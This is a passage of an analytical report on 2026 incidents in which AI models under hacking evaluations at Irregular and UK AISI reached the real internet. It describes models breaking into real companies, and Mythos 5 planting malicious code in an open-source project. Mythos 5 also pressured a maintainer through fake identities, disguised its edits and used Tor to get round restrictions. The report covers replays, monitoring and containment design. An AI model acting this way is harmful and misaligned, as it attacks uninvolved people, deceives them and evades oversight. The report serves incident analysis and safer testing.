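The day after the first disclosure, BTW Media argued that the test for restarting evaluations was whether the network, scope and monitoring kept a run away from unauthorised systems, whatever the model inferred about its target. Those controls are the right thing to fix first, because engineers know how to close a network, whereas Anthropic describes making extremely powerful models robustly aligned as an unsolved problem. But isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment,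 and then the model's behaviour matters a great deal.

The research model did stop, but it declared the real company out of scope only at action 1,238, more than 450 actions after it had begun breaking into outside systems. Its willingness to stop did not prevent the harm, which suggests that the harm did not require a reckless model.

Before the attack, the model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could see was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica. When Anthropic replayed this reasoning, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. When separate copies of the model judged each piece of evidence on its own, they took 66% of it to point to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model's unwillingness to attack real targets gave little protection because it was so bad at telling which targets were real.

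The model may also have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when a made-up company name replaced the real one, but always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

Even a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions would add up to about a 43% chance within 100 actions, if the chances were independent. But Anthropic doesn't know whether they are. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it could go on indefinitely.

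Another experiment makes it harder to separate the model's share of the blame from the environment's. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target dead. This option would probably have prevented the incident, even with the same model and the same open network.

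So the argument that both faults were necessary still holds, but the research model's run narrows what "recklessness" has to mean. A model has to hold back while it is unsure whether a target is real, because if it stops only once it is certain, the harm will already have happened.

Blame need not be split equally between two necessary causes, and it seems fairer to base it on what each company could have done beforehand. Irregular's failure was the easiest to avoid, because it involved an ordinary network control. Anthropic had more chances to prevent the harm, both when preparing the tests and when training the model.

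Anthropic had also seen milder versions of both behaviours and reported them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its pre-release audits therefore gave it no warning of misalignment this severe to pass on to Irregular.

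### Who judges the cause

Nearly all the evidence about Claude's behaviour comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in how blame is divided. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. In July it said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it wanted to protect the affected organisations.

By September 9, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic describes METR's access as wide-ranging. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

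METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its *Updates* page listed none on November 23, and its home page featured none on December 5, although METR had by then published an investigation of OpenAI's incident. Eight weeks from September 9 was November 4. The delay may only mean that the work has taken longer than planned.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic may remove from the eventual report, because its announcement of the agreement did not mention redaction. The terms of METR's other work at the company vary:

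- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.
- Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, sets out a policy that gives up the veto. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.
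- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that this had happened.

The October policy covers METR's assessments of incidents, so it may apply to the Claude investigation, but Anthropic had signed its agreement with METR at least five weeks earlier. The November terms sound broader than the policy, perhaps because METR and Anthropic had settled them before it. Redactions on that scale would do little damage to an account of what the models did, but could do much more to an explanation of why, which depends on training details that Anthropic might not want competitors to see.

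The October policy also gave six METR researchers much the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own equity in the company they evaluate.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written a month before the policy, concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

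METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because although Anthropic can't control what METR concludes, METR needs Anthropic's consent to continue beyond the eight weeks.

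Another gap is that Anthropic describes access to its own transcripts and employees but does not mention access to Irregular's engineers, network settings or logs. METR's general proposal for investigating such incidents also focuses on the model. The news site The Decoder reports that the proposal's central questions are what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives.

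Irregular has been auditing itself and has promised to share further findings where relevant. It also wants companies to agree in advance on how to exchange evidence such as transcripts. METR could work out which machines were online from Anthropic's transcripts, because these record what each command reached. The transcripts are much less likely to show who at Irregular opened the connection, or whether anyone there thought Anthropic had agreed to it.

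## One faulty environment, four developers: how OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of it and told the public

Irregular also ran hacking tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google. When Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 that Claude had reached the internet from its environment, there was a good chance that the same fault had let competitors' models do so too. Those models might have harmed people Anthropic knew nothing about. Each developer could search only its own transcripts, so only Irregular could check across all its customers.

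A host in this position has to warn its customers without revealing their secrets to one another. Developers bring it unreleased models, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of such models as confidential. Irregular's contracts may differ, but the company would have good reason not to tell Meta what Google's next model had done.

Confidentiality shouldn't delay a warning to the other customers, though. A host can tell all of them the dates its network was open without revealing anything about anyone's model. Warning an affected company is harder, because it will want to know which accounts the intruder created and which passwords it took, and those details are in the transcripts.

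A victim might need details from several developers, as the case of the fictional company whose name matched a real domain shows. Irregular reports that different models targeted the real domain and that the incident involved a few of its customers. Models from more than one developer had therefore probably broken into the same real company, which fits Anthropic's suspicion that other AI agents had left accounts there. Anthropic could tell the company what Claude had done but could only guess what other models had done. Irregular could have tried to match the leftover accounts to other customers' runs, if its contracts let it use the transcripts for this.

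### How the news travelled

OpenAI learned of an incident involving its models partly because it had disclosed another, the Hugging Face intrusion. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic.

| Developer | How it learned | Told the public | Who warned the affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
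| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | Unclear |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | August 5 | Unclear |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | September 18 | Google or Irregular |

The late-July dates for Meta and Google are based on a statement from an Irregular spokesperson. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the company contacted all "relevant labs" then. The table leaves out the January incident, which Anthropic found in August.

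Two days was a reasonable time for Irregular to search its logs and find what OpenAI's models had done. But Irregular could have sent a warning on July 27 that the network had been open, because that required no search. The delay probably exposed nobody to new attacks, since Irregular had closed the connection quickly, but an earlier warning would have let the other developers start reading their transcripts sooner.

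The bigger weakness is that the whole chain of disclosures depended on Anthropic deciding to look. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, credits the disclosures to a developer that audited its own history and contacted the victims, and warns that nothing guarantees such a response. Google's case supports his warning. Its model broke into three companies in May, but Google learned of the break-ins only after Anthropic's discovery. Neither Google nor Irregular seems to have noticed anything for about two months.

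Irregular apparently told its customers more about each other than it told the public. By August 4 it had told OpenAI about related incidents at other "labs", though it may not have named them. Only one other developer, Anthropic, had gone public by then. On August 7 Irregular refused to tell Martin whether any more clients were affected, although Google had known about its own case since late July.

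### What the three developers disclosed

OpenAI's models were attempting capture-the-flag tasks and, like Claude, had been told that they had no internet access. In one test, a model broke into the real website that shared the fictional target's name, using what OpenAI calls a basic security vulnerability. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published, Irregular had not finished its audit but had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

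OpenAI attributed the internet access to a misconfigured environment and wrote that the model had mistaken the website for part of the simulation. Anthropic had offered nearly the same explanation on July 30, then revised it after replaying the transcripts. OpenAI's post includes no comparable experiments, so its claim about what the model believed deserves some caution. OpenAI accepted that its own arrangements needed work and promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how each side reports an incident.

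Meta blamed Irregular more directly. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta's statement that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Citing the news site The Information, the report says the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal environment. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this victim, too, was a real company with the same name as the fictional one.

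Google's model, Gemini, entered systems at three companies. It guessed passwords to get into a protected system at one, and used credentials it had found in a public repository at the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), also a Reuters report, that Gemini had thought all three websites were within its scope and had stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. She referred to Irregular only as a "training partner" and said it had since changed its testing processes.

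All three accounts make the open connection sound like Irregular's mistake alone. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that each side had its own expectations of how tests that typically had internet access would run. If that is right, the misunderstanding Anthropic described was not unique to it, and OpenAI, Meta and Google may each have failed to settle the same question with Irregular.

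### Who warned the affected companies

Anthropic contacted its victims itself and gave the date when it began doing so. The other accounts are much less clear about who made contact. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" but did not say by whom. The Reuters report on Meta does not cover this. Irregular wrote that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", and Adkins used almost the same words about the three companies in Google's case. Sabin paraphrased Adkins as saying that her team contacted them.

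A company can "ensure" that a victim is notified by contacting the victim directly or by checking that someone else has. When a host and a developer both use the word, either may have relied on the other. Who makes contact also matters to the victim, because the host knows when the network was open and the developer is better placed to explain what the model did.

Google, Meta and OpenAI gave no dates for these warnings, so readers cannot tell how long the developers knew about the intrusions before the victims heard. The three companies in Google's case must have gone at least two months without knowing about the intrusions, unless they noticed for themselves.

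If several customers' models have entered the same company's systems, the host is probably best placed to contact that company first. The host can explain the fault once and then bring in each developer. Otherwise the company may receive several notices, each describing part of what happened, and have to work out for itself that they concern the same faulty environment.

### Irregular's report and its critics

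Irregular published its own account on August 14. It said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, out of respect for their processes. Further down, it said the timing had let "some of the relevant parties" finish disclosing. Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later.

Perhaps Irregular considered Google's process finished because Google had decided not to disclose. But anyone who read the report in August would have wrongly concluded that every affected customer had come forward.

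Hosts have decent reasons to let their customers publish first. Customers know their models better than the host does and may still be trying to reach victims, and a host that names a customer too early could breach its contract. Irregular could still have published the number of developers and outside organisations affected without naming any of them.

One of the main complaints in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* was that Irregular gave no totals. It gave a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but not the number of simulations, so readers could not work out the number of incidents. Its report described models reaching two outside sites, but Google's model alone had entered three companies' systems. Irregular did make clear that it was concentrating on one incident.

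Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also objected to Irregular's claim that the disclosures concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". In his view, a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He is right, at least from the victims' side, because each company that a model entered has to change its own passwords and check its own data.

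Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the name collision: an oversight, an obscure domain and the risk of newly registered names. Rechecking names before each run would mainly help with new registrations. If Irregular's engineers had missed an existing website, they would also need a better search.

His broadest complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post gave no dates for the corrective measures, named nobody responsible for them and gave no way to check whether they had worked. Irregular promised more manual review, a new internal team to challenge its assumptions, and a white paper on good practice. A customer could ask for proof of the extra review and the new team under its contract, but an affected company has no such contract.

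Some of the criticism was less fair. Irregular called manual review insufficient but still necessary, which is consistent with promising more of it, though The Record suggested that this was a contradiction. The post also says in two places, without giving details, that the affected third parties had been notified, but The Record wrote that it did not say whether they had been.

For comparison, The Record cited a report that UK AISI had published that month on incidents in its own tests. The report named the models, counted the events and gave detection times, which shows that a host can publish such details about several developers' models. However, UK AISI is a public body and does not depend on those developers for its income.

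### An agreement on transcripts

Irregular's most useful proposal is that hosts and developers should agree, before anything goes wrong, on how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence. Irregular calls for a "carefully tailored framework" but does not set out its terms.

The events of July suggest that the terms would have to let the host search every other customer's transcripts for signs of a fault when one customer reports it, and give an affected company the relevant facts without negotiating over each one. The terms would also have to settle who decides what to remove and how quickly they must decide, since a developer could otherwise delay a warning by taking a long time over its review.

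These terms may be easier to agree on than they sound. A victim needs to see the commands the model ran against its systems and the results of those commands. It rarely needs the model's written reasoning, which is probably what a developer most wants to keep from competitors. An investigator who wants to know why the model attacked needs the reasoning too, so the agreement would have to treat investigators and victims differently.

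### Was Google right to stay silent?

Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. According to Senjo M R (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, Google's reasons were that the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected the mistake. Google compared the events to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems.

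The comparison with a bug bounty doesn't work well. A company that runs a bug bounty invites people to test its systems and sets limits on what they may do. Anyone who finds a flaw then reports it, usually soon afterwards. Gemini was looking for a flag in what it took, according to Google, to be an exercise. The three companies could not have learned from Google what Gemini had found until at least two months later.

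The lack of damage is a better reason not to publicise an incident. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies, whereas Claude had downloaded user records and deleted an account. If so, Google's incidents were considerably milder than Anthropic's worst. A developer can't be expected to issue a press release every time an agent touches the wrong server, but guessing a password to enter an outside company's protected system is much more serious.

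Kerns also quotes Adkins as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Gemini did act appropriately when it stopped, but it had already broken in by then. Anthropic had been similarly reassured when its research model stopped after recognising a real company, until replays suggested that it might have stopped by luck. Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which is more encouraging than a single stop, but three cases are too few to show that it would do so reliably. Google's statement also includes no replays or transcripts that outsiders could check.

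US government guidance has since defined incidents more broadly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions which compromise the operator's controls or the intended limits of a task. Gemini's intrusions would probably qualify even though they did no damage. The guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It is voluntary and appeared after Google made its decision.

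Disclosure in early August would have done little for security, because Irregular had already fixed the fault and the three companies needed a private warning more than a public announcement. It would mainly have informed everyone else. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) named Google as an Irregular customer on August 11, and reporters had already asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. An answer from Google would have shown that the fault had reached at least four developers and prevented the false impression in Irregular's report.

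The timing also mattered for policy. In the first week of August, the White House invited Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to Claims Journal. Google may have told officials about its incidents privately, but outsiders following the discussion could not have known there had been any.

Google's silence also kept researchers from comparing Gemini with Claude while Anthropic was trying to work out why its own models had carried on. That comparison would have been worthwhile if Gemini really did stop every time. The silence is therefore hard to justify, although it probably caused the affected companies little additional harm.

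### Four developers and one vendor

Irregular quickly became important to the large developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI was citing Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for several models, and that Anthropic and the British government were using its framework for scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) describes Irregular as a three-year-old company that investors had valued at $450 million, and argues that "the concentration is the risk, not the misconfiguration".

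Because four developers shared a vendor, one open network exposed outsiders to models from all four, and it may have exposed the same company several times. Constantin points out that one misconfigured environment is mostly evidence about how developers manage a supplier. The incidents therefore can't count as four independent signs that models are getting harder to contain, as they could if each developer had lost control of its models independently.

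However, The Next Web overstates the case against developers sharing one host. Because they shared one, Anthropic's discovery led to warnings for the other three within days. If each had used a different host with its own open network, Google might still not know what Gemini did in May. With more hosts, each mistake would have fewer victims, but there would be more networks to check, and one customer's search would be less likely to uncover another's problem.

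Concentration's effect on incentives is more worrying. Developers with few other places to run their tests can't easily punish a host for a serious failure, and Irregular reports that it lost no clients. Its customers could still require better security before giving it more work. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, described keeping models offline as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Customers could ask for evidence of such measures before each round of tests.

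Dependence on Irregular also makes the remedy disruptive. Semafor reported on August 7 that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. This protected outsiders immediately, but all customers that relied on Irregular for tests with a live connection lost those tests at the same time, including customers whose models had never left the simulation.

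## The UK AI Security Institute: a host that allowed internet access on purpose

UK AISI deliberately connected its hacking tests to the internet, whereas Irregular's network was open by mistake. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's tests tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. Nobody disputes that the institute opened the connection, but there is disagreement over whether it had a good enough reason and what precautions it should have taken first.

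### The test and its results

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. From July 25, UK AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, a total of 122 times. OpenAI describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a final flag. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

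In 10 of the runs, the institute found a total of 19 actions that went beyond what the test permitted.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the others, but these percentages are rough. A single agent was responsible for most of what the institute counted. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if the first agent hadn't left those messages, accounts and files.

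The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. If the institute divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaves on average in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

### What the agents did outside the range

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

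GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder and aimed mainly at the range. In the first, the model used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public to find out whether a machine inside the range was checking GitHub for updates. It also tried to get round account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code meant for software in the range. This didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

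The reused token shows how hard it can be for an outsider to work out who is responsible. GitHub would have seen one set of credentials, used by two companies' models, from a third organisation's network. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects attribution to be one of the main legal questions these incidents raise. In this case, only the host could answer it quickly, because it held both models' transcripts.

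The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. Harm was avoided largely because of outsiders. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. The institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

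### What the institute controlled

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". He was right to treat the institute as the party that acted, because it chose the network access, wrote the prompt, built the task and ran the monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models and let the institute disable the classifiers, but they didn't run the test.

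The attacks were accidental, but the institute had allowed internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in the hacking tests, even though those were where it asked agents to carry out attacks and removed the filters that might have stopped them. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

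The prompt was better than the ones Anthropic had used with Irregular, because it named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. But it did not specify what the agents could do on the internet. They had permission to go online for tools, and no rule forbade creating accounts or contacting people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute's technical report lists this omission and the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors.

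A careful human tester would probably have understood that a stranger's software project was off limits, since the prompt authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. The institute expected the models to understand this too. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary before for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. The institute therefore relied on the developers' training as a safeguard, while the developers relied on the institute's environment to contain any behaviour the training failed to prevent.

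Mistakes in the task made this worse. In a number of runs, the institute had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge, which left it to choose between giving up and breaking the rules. Most of the Irregular incidents also began after Claude had failed at the exercise or lost its target, which suggests that broken tasks are a safety problem as well as a measurement problem. Broken tasks don't fully explain the behaviour here, though, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

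The range may also have drawn the agents' attention to GitHub. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's study of that model's part in the incident, quotes an answer in which a model cited records of a machine inside the range contacting GitHub every minute or two. The model took this as a sign that the project's maintainer belonged to the exercise. The researchers class that inference as invalid, and it is, because many machines contact GitHub. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been investigating the same connection to GitHub as a possible route into the range. When a simulated network appears to depend on a real public service, the host should expect agents to examine that service, and should either replace it with a copy or block it.

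### Would a clearer prompt have been enough?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how Mythos 5 would have behaved with better information. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added facts to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's commands.

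When the researchers added about four facts and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually acknowledged that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 facts added. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than evidence about who the maintainer was. Anthropic found the same pattern when it replayed the Irregular incident. The institute's test had only 25 replays, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The test may also understate what a good prompt would do, because the prohibition appeared in a summary when Mythos 5 already had its plan. An operator would normally put it in the instructions at the start.

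Even so, a host that runs a challenge dozens of times can't accept a failure rate of several per cent when each failure means an attack on a third party. The institute should have stated the limits on internet use, but it would still have needed a network that enforced them.

Six of the seven models that the researchers compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. One of the six was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done little in the July test. The replays seem to have started from Mythos 5's plan, so they are better evidence that Sol would continue an attack than that it would start one. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test.

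The problem seen in July therefore extends beyond one unusually bad model, and hosts may have to wait a long time for better-behaved ones. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its publications, includes a September evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, as Mythos 5 tried to do.

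### From detection to disclosure

Ten days passed between the start of the test and the institute's report:

- On July 25, UK AISI began its test, and the unsanctioned behaviour started the same day.
- On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.
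- On August 3, the institute told OpenAI.
- On August 4, it published its report.

The response on July 28 was fast, but the activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring raised the alert because the agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

OpenAI learned of the incident six days after it was detected, whereas Irregular called OpenAI two days after Anthropic called Irregular. The institute spent part of the six days reviewing all the runs, so it may have been late to discover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident. Still, it could have told every developer on July 28 that it had stopped a test because an agent had attacked outsiders. Other organisations may have been testing the same models with open internet connections that week.

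Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have published when Anthropic heard. Anthropic must have known by August 4, when it commented on the report. CTech reported that it was still working with the institute then to get more details. Both developers' comments that day focused on the test conditions. Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, while an OpenAI spokesperson stressed the reduced safeguards, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

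Perhaps a more important warning should have gone from Anthropic to the institute. By July 24 Anthropic knew that Mythos 5, running online without classifiers, had attacked real systems by publishing malicious software. The next day the institute started running the same model online without classifiers, and the model tried something very similar. The institute's account mentions no warning from Anthropic. Anthropic may not have known that a test was about to begin, but it knew that the institute had permission to run its models without classifiers. Anthropic could have sent a short message to every tester with that permission without finishing its investigation or naming a victim, and this might have prevented the incident.

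The institute had other reasons to be cautious. On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the institute had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

### How the institute dealt with GitHub and the people contacted

UK AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. The two organisations then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the model had interacted with. The institute also contacted other affected parties.

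Working through GitHub made sense because its users often go by pseudonyms, and GitHub can reach account holders whom the institute could not identify. The warning also mattered for reasons beyond security, because some of these people had been dealing with fake identities and might otherwise have gone on believing that real people had pressured them.

The clean-up also protected outsiders from later agents, since agents in the test had already picked up accounts and instructions that others had left. The institute gave no dates for these contacts, so it is unclear whether the maintainer heard within a day of July 28 or only shortly before everyone else.

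### The argument over internet access

According to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some observers thought the institute obviously should not have given the models open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face intrusion. Others objected to calling the agents "rogue", because an agent told to hack may well hack real systems to reach its goal. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a more favourable view of the institute, which had released some of its prompts.

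The institute argues that internet access makes its evaluations more realistic. Its job is to tell the government what a capable attacker could do with a model, and an attacker can download tools, look up known weaknesses and rent servers.

One argument for isolating test environments is that people outside them bear the risk without having agreed to it. Another is that isolation works whatever the model believes about its surroundings. The institute has since adopted much of this view, writing in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October by halting live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted an unauthorised form, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026).

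The realism argument is sound, but it supports much less access than the institute gave. The institute opened the connection so that agents could download tools. That requires reading from the internet, but almost everything that went wrong involved writing to it, by creating accounts, posting code or sending messages. A host could let agents download what they need and block all other access.

Several arrangements fall between an open connection and a sealed network:

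- *Local copies.* The host stores the tools and documentation that an attacker would be likely to want inside the sandbox. This is the safest option, but the agent can use only what the host thought to include.
- *Filtered access.* The agent can reach a list of approved sites through a gateway that permits downloads and blocks logins, posts and uploads. A list of sites alone isn't enough, because GitHub is both a place to get tools and the place where Mythos 5 attacked people.
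- *A simulated internet.* The host builds imitation websites, services and people, so that an agent can attempt deception without deceiving anyone.
- *Live monitoring.* The host leaves more of the internet open and relies on stopping the run when the agent goes out of scope.

A simulated internet is the only one of these that can measure skills such as deceiving a maintainer, because testing those skills on real people would require their consent. However, models may recognise the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from part of their study because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. This is a serious problem when studying whether a model *would* attack, but it matters less when testing whether it *can*, since an agent that knows its target is simulated can still show how well it attacks.

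Live monitoring would probably have helped in July, because the most serious attack took many steps and depended on replies from people. But it is a poor substitute for blocking, because a monitor has to recognise harm before it is complete, and some harmful actions take a single command. It makes more sense as a second layer over filtered access, where any attempt to get past the filter is a clear warning sign.

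### Does access change the score?

The argument for realism depends on agents doing measurably better online, and there is little public evidence that they do. The institute's test compared two ranges, with internet access as a standard condition, so it can't show what the access added. The attacks on outsiders don't seem to have helped. The most serious ones failed, and OpenAI writes that its model's unsanctioned actions weren't necessary to complete the task.

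Internet access probably has some effect on results, because other test conditions do. The institute reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing. With Irregular, it also found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking tasks.

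Internet access could raise an agent's score realistically by letting it find tools online as a real attacker would. It could also distort the score by letting the agent cheat with a published solution to the exercise. A higher score with internet access therefore wouldn't prove that the sealed test had underestimated the model.

A host could measure this by running the same models on the same range without a connection, with filtered downloads and with a simulated internet, then reading the transcripts to see what the models used the extra access for. If filtered downloads recovered most of the difference, the case for an open connection would be very weak. If they didn't, the host would know what information it was giving up by not allowing an open connection, and could decide whether getting it justified building a better simulation.

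### What a public body can and cannot do

Unlike Irregular, UK AISI doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing in September, though nothing public links that decision to the July incident. Any pressure to be polite has not stopped the institute from publishing unflattering findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

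The voluntary arrangement also limits what the institute can demand of developers when it hosts a test. It could ask for a warning whenever a model misbehaves in someone else's environment, but a developer could refuse. The institute does not seem to want the power to compel developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it writes that it is not seeking to mandate requirements and hopes to develop shared practices with industry.

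After the incident, the institute and Anthropic relied on goodwill to reach a workable agreement about sharing evidence. A few researchers at each organisation could study the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group at each could read versions without the sensitive information. Irregular had called for such a framework but had not set out terms. The institute and Anthropic then analysed the incident separately, discussed their findings and both published on October 23. Their agreement was easier to reach than the one Irregular called for would be, because the most serious behaviour came from one developer's model and the institute had no contracts with other customers to protect.

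### The reforms and the missing review

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could restart most of its evaluations.

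| | In July | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by default in hacking tests | Staff must justify access for each test, with finer control over what agents can reach |
| Monitoring | General security alerts, after the event | Monitors that watch the run and can flag or block actions out of scope |
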